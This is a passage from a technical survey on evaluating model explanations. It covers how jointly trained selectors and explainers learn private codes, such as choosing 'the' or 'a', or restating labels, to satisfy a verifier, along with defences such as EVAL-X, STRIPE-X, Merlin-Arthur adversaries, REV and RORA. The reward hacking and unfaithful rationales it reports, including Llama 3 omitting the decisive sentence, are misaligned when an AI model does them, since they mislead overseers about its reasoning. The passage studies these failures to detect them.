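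Whichever arrangement the developer chooses, a held-out verifier should score the explanations before and after training. If the training verifier's recovery rate rises from 60% to 95% while the held-out verifier's rises only from 60% to 65%, most of the gain probably comes from a private code or from quirks of the training verifier. A low held-out score can also mean that the held-out verifier is weak, so the developer should first measure how well it recovers labels from human explanations. Agreement between the two verifiers is less informative, since both will accept an explanation that just restates the label. If the developer uses the held-out scores to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, the final evaluation needs another verifier that played no part in those decisions.

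## When selected words act as a code for the answer

Private codes are easiest to study in extractive rationales, where the explainer can only choose words from the input. Either the content of those words or the explainer's choice of them must convey the label. The choice alone can be enough, and researchers have found several trained systems that convey the label this way.

### Selecting words and predicting from them

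Most of this research builds on a design that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. A selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. It samples a set of words from these probabilities, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. The second network does the job of a verifier, except that its output is also the system's prediction. Lei and colleagues trained the two networks together to minimise

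cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The second term favours short rationales, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. The selector learns from sampled rationales, much as in REINFORCE, without examples of the words people would choose.

The test data were beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. If a beer gets five stars for appearance, a good rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In 994 reviews, people had marked which sentences discuss each aspect. Comparing the selected words with these marks measures only how plausible the rationales are. Of the words the system selected for appearance, 96.3% were in sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a system based on attention weights.

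The second network can't use a word it never receives, but the selector's choice of words can itself convey information, as with the time-series forecaster described earlier.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song et al., 2018) adapted the design to explain an existing model. Its method, L2X, keeps the predictor frozen and trains a selector to pick a fixed number of features that have as much mutual information as possible with the predictor's output. A verifier supplies the usual lower bound, and the selector and verifier train together using the softmax relaxation described earlier. On film reviews averaging 231 words, L2X picked ten words from each. Given only those words, the predictor gave its original label for over 90% of reviews. People who read only the ten words agreed with the predictor 84.4% of the time, slightly more than people who read the full reviews (83.3%). These readers took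 no part in the training, so the words must have expressed a sentiment that people recognise, although the training objective doesn't require this.

### One bit from "the" and "a"

Suppose a predictor labels half of all reviews positive, every review contains both "the" and "a", and the selector may keep one word. The selector keeps "the" when the label is positive and "a" when it is negative. A verifier trained alongside this selector soon learns to recover the label from the kept word every time. Its loss is then zero, so the lower bound on the mutual information between the kept word and the label is the full 1 bit. The bound is correct, because with this selector the kept word determines the label.

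Another verifier, trained on words picked at random from the same reviews, gives each label a probability of 0.5 whichever word it receives, because "the" appears as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. Its accuracy is 50%, its loss is 1 bit and its bound is 0 bits.

The first verifier learns how likely a review is to be positive given that the selector *chose* "the", while the second learns how likely it is given that the review *contains* "the". A person who reads the rationale as evidence wants the second probability. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the verifier's output matches the true probability of the label given the selected features. Joint training instead pushes the verifier towards the first probability.

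As with the sentence about black clothing, joint training can turn a chance difference in word selection into a code. Suppose an untrained selector keeps "the" for 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, and "a" for the rest. The verifier learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.55 after "the" and 0.45 after "a". On a positive review, keeping "the" then earns a reward of log₂ 0.55, or −0.86, while keeping "a" earns −1.15. The selector therefore learns to keep "the" more often for positive reviews, and when the split reaches 90% to 10%, the advantage of following the code has grown from 0.29 bits to 3.17. With the randomly trained verifier, the advantage stays at zero. Keeping a word like "delicious" would give the selector a larger advantage from the start, but only if it finds such words before a code is established.

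### Checking the words left out

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure "degeneration" in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They trained a system like Lei's to judge whether a review described a beer's appearance favourably, and it tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could have used different colours as a code for each label. Drinkers may simply prefer dark beers, but accuracy was only 76.4%, against 82.3% from the full text, which suggests that the pattern did not carry over well to new reviews.

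Their remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector pays a penalty unless this network does worse than the verifier by a margin h:

penalty = max(0, verifier's loss − third network's loss + h)

A selector that keeps only "the" or "a" leaves "delicious" among the unselected words, so the third network predicts the label easily and the selector receives the penalty.

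Yu and colleagues also gave the selector the label that a classifier predicts from the full text. Explainers that run after the prediction normally have this label too. The table shows results for another set of appearance reviews, on which a full-text classifier was 87.1% accurate. The selectors kept about eight words per review.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from words left out |
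|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Without the predicted label | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Without the predicted label, plus third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| With the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| With the predicted label, plus third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

When the selector received the predicted label, the verifier did almost as well with the selected words as with the full text. Yet removing those words hurt prediction less than removing random words, so the choice of words must have been signalling the label. Adding the third network largely fixed this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Two human judges tried to guess the sentiment from the words left out. They were right 58.0% of the time with the three-network system and 63.5% with the original design. A rate of 50% would mean that no useful words remained.

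This penalty encourages the selector to include the informative words, but the selector can still add a code to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*. In one of their examples, a system of Lei's kind correctly classified a review of a beer's aroma as negative from a single selected hyphen. They add a second classifier, which is trained on full texts, then frozen and used to predict the label from the selected words. It never trains on the selector's output, so it can't learn the selector's code. Their method's F1 score for overlap with human rationales was up to 8.6% higher than that of the best earlier method.

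They also describe an easy diagnostic, which is to run the jointly trained verifier on complete texts. If it is accurate on rationales but fails on full reviews, it has probably learned to detect something other than sentiment. Among five versions of a system trained on hotel reviews, those with higher full-text accuracy also produced rationales closer to human ones. The frozen classifier, however, may misjudge good rationales because a few selected words look nothing like the full texts it was trained on.

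### Training the verifier on random selections

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training can favor codes. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and every selected feature adds a penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature. The selector can achieve this by classifying the input itself and selecting a feature whose position stands for the label. For images of handwritten digits, it could keep the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. The verifier then reads the digit from the position of the pixel. An honest rationale needs more pixels to achieve the same accuracy, so it incurs a larger penalty.

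Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to train the verifier on random selections. For each training example, they keep or drop each feature by coin flip. The choice of features then carries no information about the label, so the verifier can learn only from the features' values. EVAL-X uses such a verifier to score the selections of any method, and REAL-X trains a selector against one.

The experiment compared REAL-X with L2X, with another joint method, INVASE, and with BASE-X, which optimises its selector the way REAL-X does but trains the verifier jointly with the selector. The task was to identify one of ten digits.

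| Method | Accuracy of the method's own verifier | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reaches 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, which is clearly acting as a code for the answer. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is most informative for a developer, because they differ mainly in how the verifier trains.

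EVAL-X's low score for L2X needs careful interpretation, however, because the evaluator wasn't trained on single pixels. Its training kept or dropped each of the 784 pixels by a coin flip, which leaves about 392 and practically never just one. This hardly matters here, because a single pixel can't identify a digit. But a developer who wants to check rationales of five or ten words should vary the proportion of words kept in training to include very short selections.

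On chest X-rays, the methods had to detect an enlarged heart, which about half the patients had. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own verifier to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29.

An earlier test, ROAR, retrains a model on inputs masked according to the explanation. Jethani and colleagues note that the new model can learn whatever code the masks contain, as a restarted verifier can.

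### A formal definition of encoding

Some codes use relevant words. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers these too. Write v for the positions that the selector keeps and a for the values found there. An explanation method is *encoding* if, for some selections that it actually makes,

p(label | values at v are a, and the selector chose v) ≠ p(label | values at v are a)

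In the "the" and "a" example, when "the" is selected, the left side for "positive" is 1 and the right side is 0.5. If the two sides are always equal, the choice of words gives no information about the answer beyond what the words themselves give.

A small example from their paper shows a less obvious case. The inputs A, B and C are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and C is a switch that determines whether the label depends on A or B. If C is 1, the label equals A with probability 0.9 and is the opposite value otherwise. If C is 0, it depends on B in the same way. Similarly, in patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, can mean that a heart scan is the best guide to their risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful.

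A selector that reads C and then keeps only the input that C points to always picks a relevant input, but it is encoding because its choice reveals C. The label is 1 with probability 0.7 if we know only that A is 1, and with probability 0.9 if we also know that the selector chose A.

EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log probability of the label given the values alone. The scores below assume an ideal evaluator and base-2 logarithms.

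| Explanation | EVAL-X score | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| The switch and the input it points to | −0.47 | No |
| Only the input it points to | −0.64 | Yes |
| Always A | −0.88 | No |
| Always the switch | −1.00 | No |

An explanation that does not encode gets the highest score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They call this property *weak detection*. *Strong detection* would require every non-encoding explanation to score above every encoding one, and EVAL-X fails this, since the second row scores above the third and fourth. The failure matters because developers usually limit the length of an explanation. With a limit of one input, an encoding explanation gets the best available score. Puli and colleagues saw this happen on images where a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, on every image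 it selected the relevant animal and omitted the colour.

Checking what the explanation leaves out doesn't detect this encoding. Once the selector has removed the input that C points to, the two remaining inputs give no information about the label. ROAR, which Puli and colleagues analyse as a test of this kind, gives the encoding explanation a perfect score. The third network that Yu and colleagues use would not penalise it either.

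To obtain strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for the information that the choice adds:

STRIPE-X score = EVAL-X score − α × average I(whether the selector chose v; label | values at v)

For the encoding explanation in the table, the mutual information is about 0.147 bits. Setting α to 20, as in the experiments, lowers the score from −0.64 to about −3.57. A non-encoding explanation cannot score below −H(Y), which is −1 bit here, so any lower score shows that the explanation is encoding. But the developer has to estimate the penalty with another trained classifier, and a weight of 20 multiplies any error in that estimate.

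They also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". Each review ended with either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told the model to predict the sentiment and select every word it relied on. On more than 70% of the data, the model selected the adjective that applied to the movie but omitted the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78 in natural-log units, far below the threshold of −0.69. A reader of these selections would wrongly conclude that only the adjectives mattered.

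### An adversary that reuses the code

Another way to discourage codes is to train with an opponent that exploits them. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, train a verifier, Arthur, with two selectors. Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects features that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur is not told which selector chose the features, and he may answer "don't know".

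If Merlin sends "the" for positive reviews, Morgana can send "the" from a negative review, and Arthur will wrongly call that review positive. Arthur can avoid this only by answering "don't know" when he receives "the", but then the code no longer helps Merlin. Merlin does better by sending words that Morgana can rarely find in reviews of the other class.

The resulting guarantee concerns *precision*. Take a random input and the feature that Merlin selects from it, then draw another random input that contains the same feature. Precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

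precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B]

Here ε_c is the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the correct class, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken for the worse of the two classes. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. A developer can measure all three on test data. The other two quantities are harder to obtain:

- α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's, on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could have used. If Morgana searches poorly, Arthur looks more reliable than he is.
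- κ measures *asymmetric feature correlation*, which is high when a group of features is spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

Suppose Merlin fails on 5% of inputs, Morgana succeeds on 2%, and the other three quantities are all 1. Precision is then at least 0.93, so the average feature carries at least 0.63 bits about the class. If κ is 10 instead, the lower bound on precision drops to 0.78 and the lower bound on information drops to 0.23 bits.

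Their example of a high κ uses pictures of fish and fruit. One class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and one with all six fruits. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, and one with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none indicates the class. But if Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, he succeeds on six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two pictures with six objects. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. They conjecture that such groups of features would be hard for Merlin to find even where they exist.

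One experiment used census data to train a system that accepted only men. Merlin could show Arthur one feature of each person and was penalized for showing their sex. When the training ignored Morgana, Merlin hid the discrimination by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. Under a larger penalty, Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to about 45%, close to chance. On pairs of handwritten digits, the calculated bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but very loose for small ones, which people would most want as explanations.

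### Words that predict the label without having produced it

Random selections and adversaries are both meant to ensure that the selected words themselves predict the label. But a rationale can predict the label without containing anything the predictor used.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They took a film-review classifier that was 92.5% accurate and built explanations from its predicted label alone. For a positive prediction, their method outputs the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews in the training data, and for a negative prediction, those most typical of negative reviews. EVAL-X's accuracy on these explanations was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues counted explanations as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than ten points below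 the classifier's, so explanations of ten or more words went undetected.

They treat this as a failure of EVAL-X to detect encoding. By Puli and colleagues' definition, though, the longer explanations may hardly encode at all, because a hundred words typical of positive reviews do predict a positive label. The explanations are still uninformative about the classifier, because the method would choose the same words for any other classifier that gave the same label.

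In their second method, they trained four copies of the evaluator with different random seeds and used them to choose words that would lead the real evaluator to the predicted label. These explanations passed when they were at least 50 words long. A held-out verifier that differs from the training verifier only in its random seed therefore offers little protection against words that act as a code.

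Many systems for selecting rationales maximise mutual information with the label, and several recent papers object to this criterion because it rewards any word that correlates with the label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes selectors that sometimes choose a spurious signal instead of the text that determines the label. In the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for a beer's smell helps to predict its rating for appearance. Random selections don't remove this correlation, because it is in the reviews themselves. Wäldchen and colleagues found the same limit in census data, where marital status and relationship correlate with sex. When they left these features in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex.

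Selecting words can also create a correlation that is not in the original data, as with "the" and "a". *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns in its subtitle of spurious correlations "in even clean datasets". Cleaning the data is therefore not enough to prevent such correlations if the selector and verifier still train together.

If the predictor uses words about a beer's smell to predict its appearance label, a faithful rationale must include them, but selecting them scores equally well on mutual information if the predictor ignores them. Training the verifier on the predictor's labels instead of the true ones doesn't solve this, because words about smell will still correlate with the labels of a predictor that uses only words about appearance.

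One remedy is to add copies of the training texts in which only the text that determines the label is changed. This weakens the correlation between the spurious words and the label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* acknowledges that doing this perfectly would require knowing which text determines the label, which is what the selector is supposed to find. In practice, the method can only aim to weaken the spurious correlation more than the real one.

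*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) raises the separate objection that mutual information has diminishing returns. Suppose two phrases in a review both influenced the predictor, and the first alone lets the verifier assign the right label a probability of 0.95. With two equally likely labels, at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so the second phrase can add little information. If the selector is penalized for each extra word, it will probably leave the second phrase out of the rationale, even though that phrase may have mattered just as much to the predictor.

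Their alternative looks for the parts of the input that the network can use, rather than the parts that best reproduce its prediction. It measures how well candidate words match the network's weights by the length (norm) of the vectors that represent them. On four text datasets and one graph dataset, it found better rationales than mutual information and its improved variants. The criterion is closer to the network's own processing, but a network may be able to use a word that made no difference to a particular prediction.

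## When a written explanation gives the answer away

A free-text explainer can write the answer directly instead of using a private code. *Label leakage* means that an explanation reveals the predicted label, by restating it or by its form. Even a held-out verifier will accept the explanation "This is a contradiction", because it states the label.

### How explanations leak

The most obvious way for an explanation to give the answer away is to restate the label. In natural language inference, the explanation "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" joins the premise to the hypothesis with "indicates", which here means entailment. A verifier can recover the label from that verb, but the explanation leaves out the reason, that surf breaks on beaches.

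A sentence template can reveal the label too. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from e-SNLI. In the premise, a clergyman puts a black substance on a man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The label is neutral, and the human explanation is "You can not infer they are at church". The words "You can not infer" would fit almost any neutral pair, so a verifier can learn to answer "neutral" from those words alone.

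In multiple-choice questions, the explainer can repeat the chosen option. One commonsense question is where John found his old water hose, which was near his car. The options are a garden shed, a hardware store and a garage. A model in the same paper explained its choice with "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses", which is false but identifies the answer.

An explainer that runs after the prediction has the label in its input, so it can easily give the answer away. A model trained on reasoning written with the answer in view can also state the answer early, even when it isn't given the answer itself. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained student models on reasoning that another model had written either with or without seeing the answer, then had them solve new mathematics problems without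 the answers. One student stated the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7% of cases after training on reasoning written with the answer in view, compared with 36.5% after training on reasoning written without it.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed a score to limit the influence of leaks. Their observer is a verifier that can read the input as well as the explanation. They train a small language model, T5-Base, as the observer on the predictor's outputs. During training they randomly hide either the input or the explanation, so that the same observer can predict from both, from the input alone, or from the explanation alone.

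An explanation counts as leaking if the observer recovers the label from the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is 1 if the observer is right only when it has the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability* averages the gain within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

adjusted score = ½ × (average gain on leaking explanations + average gain on the rest)

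Suppose 800 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer. The observer's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points on those and falls by 4 on the other 200. The raw gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 4, or 15.2 points. The adjusted score averages the two groups equally, so it is (20 − 4)/2, or 8 points.

The adjustment limits how much the leaking group counts, but leaking can still raise the score. If the observer was right 80% of the time from the input alone, 800 bare restatements would raise its accuracy on those examples to 100%. This 20-point gain would come entirely from leaking, and it would add 10 points to the adjusted score. The equal weighting also makes the score unstable when nearly every explanation leaks. If 990 explanations leaked, half the score would depend on the other ten, and one more correct guess among them would raise the score by 5 points.

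By the observer's estimate, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, as do about 85% of those in CoS-E, the set of explanations for commonsense questions. Hase and colleagues compared these with four kinds of model explanation. In the table, the adjusted scores are in percentage points, and the observer's accuracy is for predictions from both the input and the explanation.

| Source of explanations | Adjusted score, inference | Observer's accuracy, inference | Adjusted score, commonsense | Observer's accuracy, commonsense |
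|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 98.36% | 14.73 | 90.11% |
| One network predicts and explains; explainer not given the label | −15.83 | 93.72% | −7.07 | 81.05% |
| One network predicts and explains; explainer given the label | 4.34 | 99.97% | −1.31 | 92.31% |
| One network explains, another then predicts | 0.55 | 93.87% | 3.76 | 82.21% |
| One network explains every possible answer, another then chooses | 6.74 | 99.84% | 10.32 | 88.53% |

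Two of the models would rank ahead of people on inference by the observer's raw accuracy, one of them at 99.97%. That model's adjusted score is only 4.34, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 4 points either way, because so few of its explanations fall in the non-leaking group. The scores also depend on which language model is the observer. With RoBERTa-Large instead, human explanations of inference labels scored −1.09.

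Three of the researchers then took the observer's role on 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leak correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their gains correlated less well with the model's (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality did not track the gains. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could recover the answer from the explanation alone. People seem to like explanations that leak, so ordinary quality ratings are a poor safeguard against leakage.

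### Training the explainer on the observer's success

Hase and colleagues also trained explainers to help the observer, which makes their paper a direct test of verifier training. They used the two designs in which one network both predicts and explains. This network and the observer trained together. The network kept learning the task and kept imitating human explanations, and a third term rewarded it when the observer recovered its prediction. The reward included a penalty for leaking:

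reward = α × q(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) × q(ŷ | e)

Here q(ŷ | x, e) is the observer's probability for the predicted label given the input and the explanation, and q(ŷ | e) is its probability given the explanation alone. The researchers tried two methods of training through the sampled text, REINFORCE with this reward and a straight-through gradient with the logarithms of the same probabilities.

With α at 0.8, as in the REINFORCE runs, the penalty can leave a proper argument with a lower reward than a restatement of the label or a vague hint. If the explainer writes "This is a contradiction" for the stick pair, and the observer gives contradiction a probability of 0.99 with or without the input, the reward is 0.594. A proper argument, "Holding a stick means the hands are not empty", might yield 0.95 both ways, for a reward of 0.57. A vague hint such as "Look at the adult's hands" might yield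 0.9 with the input but only one third without it. Its reward would be the highest, 0.653, because the observer can't predict the label from the hint alone.

The table shows the adjusted scores before and after this training.

| Explainer and task | Ordinary training | Straight-through | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given the label, inference | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| Given the label, inference | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
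| Not given the label, commonsense | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| Given the label, commonsense | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

The straight-through version reduced leakage. For the explainer that receives the label, the share of leaking commonsense explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. Three of the four adjusted scores improved, but only one change, from −15.83 to −10.08, was statistically significant. Even that improvement is doubtful. When the researchers retrained the ordinary system with two other random seeds, it scored −5.55 and −4.66, better than the explainer trained with the observer. They had also used the adjusted score itself to choose the penalty's weight and which version of each explainer to keep.

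The observer's overall success did not generally rise either. On commonsense questions, a new and larger observer recovered 92.31% of predictions from the label-given explainer's explanations before this training and 87.68% afterwards. REINFORCE was unstable and lowered recovery to 77.47%. Its explanations also moved furthest from human ones, perhaps because its loss gave imitation a weight of only 2.5%, compared with 15% in the straight-through version. Neither method changed task accuracy significantly.

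The models were small, so the results don't rule out verifier training with better ones. They show that a leakage penalty can work as intended without making explanations clearly more useful. Hase and colleagues report only versions with the penalty, so we can't tell from the experiment how much an explainer would leak without it.

In a later experiment on a larger model, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter explainer that receives a problem together with its solution. A student model reads the problem and the explanation, and the explainer earns a reward when the student gives the solution a high probability. The explainer has the same incentive to restate the target as one trained with a backward verifier, although the target here is a supplied solution rather than the explainer's own prediction.

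The reward has a second term that discourages restating the answer. At each word of the explanation, it compares the explainer's probabilities, computed given the solution, with the student's, computed from only the problem and the preceding words. The larger the KL divergence between them, the lower the reward. Stating the answer in the first sentence therefore lowers the reward much more than a step that follows naturally from the problem, because a student given only the problem would assign the answer a low probability.

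When Cetin and colleagues removed the second term from the reward, the explainer learned only to repeat the solution, and its explanations became much shorter. They then trained new students on each explainer's output. Across three sets of mathematics and science problems, students averaged 49.50 when the explainer was trained with the full reward and 34.10 when it was trained without the second term. The same student model scored 39.17 without this training, so training on the explanations that best passed the check lowered its score.

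The extra term can make explanations less faithful. It rewards steps that the student would be likely to produce itself, so it would probably penalise a true report that the predictor had relied on a shortcut such as the word "nothing".

### REV: subtracting a bare restatement

Chen and colleagues took a different approach in REV, which gives credit only for what an explanation adds to a restatement. They first combine the question and the answer into a plain sentence b, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". One evaluator predicts the answer from b alone, and another from b and the explanation together:

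REV = log q₁(y | e, b) − log q₂(y | b)

The score is a conditional version of V-information, with the restatement b as the baseline. An explanation that only repeats b should score about zero, and one that supports another answer should score below zero. For natural language inference, Chen and colleagues start from the template "premise implies hypothesis", or its equivalent for the other labels, and have a model paraphrase it so that the evaluators can't just learn the template.

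On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with more careful human explanations than CoS-E, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as people did. Leakage-adjusted simulatability gave quite high scores to the bare restatements, which REV is designed not to do. Irrelevant sentences that contained the answer still received some credit under REV, averaging 0.26 compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions.

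Human explanations had average REV scores of 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the e-SNLI score to explanations that follow a template for each label. The score may also be low because a restatement such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" already reveals the label, which leaves even an excellent explanation almost nothing to add. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to REV in general.

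REV also scores explanations for supporting a wrong answer, as a backward verifier should. On commonsense questions, the written reasoning of two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA only 59%.

### RORA: making the evaluator ignore leaks

Jiang and colleagues instead compare the explanation with the input, as in ordinary added information, but train the evaluator to disregard leaking words. If E_L stands for the leaking part of the explanation, RORA aims to measure I_V(E without E_L → Y | X). This takes three steps:

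1. A very small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are likely to be leaks. An attribution method identifies those words across the whole dataset.
2. A language model rewrites only the flagged words to suit each possible label. "The answer is True" also becomes "The answer is False", while the correct label in the data stays the same.
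3. The evaluator trains on all these versions, with a penalty unless the same way of predicting works equally well on each. A statement of the answer is now wrong in some versions, so relying on it no longer pays.

The final score is the average of

log q_r(y | x, e) − log q_i(y | x)

where q_r is this robust evaluator and q_i is an evaluator that reads only the input.

On StrategyQA, RORA lowers the score of a sentence that only states the answer from 0.673 (unadjusted) to 0.038. The score of the facts that people listed barely changes, from 0.121 to 0.115. The next table compares REV with RORA. Their scales differ, so only the order within each column matters.

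| Explanation | REV, StrategyQA | RORA, StrategyQA | REV, ECQA | RORA, ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human explanation plus the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Question and answer as one sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| Answer only | 0.147 | 0.038 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

The two scores largely agree on ECQA, where every question has its own options, but disagree on StrategyQA, where the answer is always true or false. REV's baseline on StrategyQA is a sentence like "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", which doesn't contain the word "true". Adding "The answer is True" therefore helps the evaluator, and REV counts this as new information. Leakage-adjusted simulatability did worse. It was undefined for StrategyQA explanations that stated the answer, because they all leaked, and on ECQA it scored the answer alone higher (0.506)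 than the human explanation (0.365).

An explanation can also get a high REV score by just repeating the question. REV's evaluators are never given the original question, so repeating it lets them compare the question with the restatement and work out the answer. Jiang and colleagues measured a REV score of 0.436 for such explanations, higher than for either human explanation in the table.

They also asked people to judge explanations that four language models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions. The correlation with these judgements was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as people did, with GPT-4 first, while REV ranked the weakest model, Flan-T5, first. This suggests that REV is unreliable when the labels are fixed, as they also are in natural language inference. It doesn't contradict the agreement that Chen and colleagues found, because they used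 ECQA.

RORA is harder to run because it requires several trained models and a threshold for flagging words. If the penalty in the third step is too strong, all scores drop towards zero. Jiang and colleagues also point out that RORA does not test whether an explanation is true.

### Leakage when the observer is a large language model

A large language model can act as the observer without any training, so these tests take less work. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two problems with this. They gave language models of up to 15 billion parameters examples of a text classifier's decisions, with explanations, and asked them to predict its decisions on new texts. The new texts came without explanations, so the models could not copy the answer from one.

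The observers mostly ignored the explanations and did the classification task themselves. The researchers balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time. Always giving the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Observers that received only the task description and the class names still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes there. Adding explanations raised their scores only slightly.

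The usual remedy is to replace the class names with labels like "Class_1", so the observer has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a useless explanation that only names the class, such as "surgeon". The useless explanation beat every real explanation method of the same type, because it revealed which class each anonymous label stood for. Synonyms would reveal this as well. Withholding explanations at test time therefore doesn't prevent leakage if the explanations in the examples can reveal what the labels mean.

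Other recent systems include a leakage check in the reward. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them. The rewriter earns a point for a correct solution and is penalized if the new wording makes the answer too easy to predict. A judge model measures how predictable the answer is by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the judge is choosing between at each step. If rewriting lowers the answer's perplexity from 20 to 2, the ratio is 10, and the penalty applies if the threshold is below 10. An explainer would need a high threshold, because a good explanation also makes the answer much easier to predict.

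Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead have an observer predict the model's answer to a changed input. They compare this observer with one that knows only the model's original answer, which is all that an explanation that merely restates the answer could provide.

### Masking, paraphrasing and restatement baselines

The simplest control is to mask the label words before the verifier reads the explanation, as Parfenova did with chess moves. This catches "contradiction" and "garage" but misses synonyms, and the words around a gap can also reveal what was masked. In "The adult [blank] walk away", the verb form suggests that the missing words are "does not". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can exploit such clues. RORA leaves fewer clues by replacing the masked words with natural text.

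Paraphrasing every explanation with a separate model can remove templates and quirks of wording, but not a restatement of the answer, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

Cutting the explanation off before it states the answer is often better than masking single words. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds this point in a model's reasoning by exact match when the answer is a whole number. For other answers it uses a language-model judge, which also detects paraphrases. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions on each dataset by hand. A developer can give the verifier only the input and the text before the cut. The cut removes all of "This is a contradiction", but for the stick pair it leaves "Holds a stick implies using hands", which should still raise the probability of contradiction above what the verifier reaches from the input alone.

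A restatement baseline takes little enough work to include in every evaluation. The developer writes a bare restatement of each prediction and scores it the same way as the real explanations. If the restatements score as high or higher, the score can't distinguish explanations that give a reason from those that only repeat the answer. Evaluations with human raters need a similar control. Both Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues first asked raters whether an explanation justified the answer, and then how much information it added beyond repeating the question and answer.

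### When a good explanation has to imply its answer

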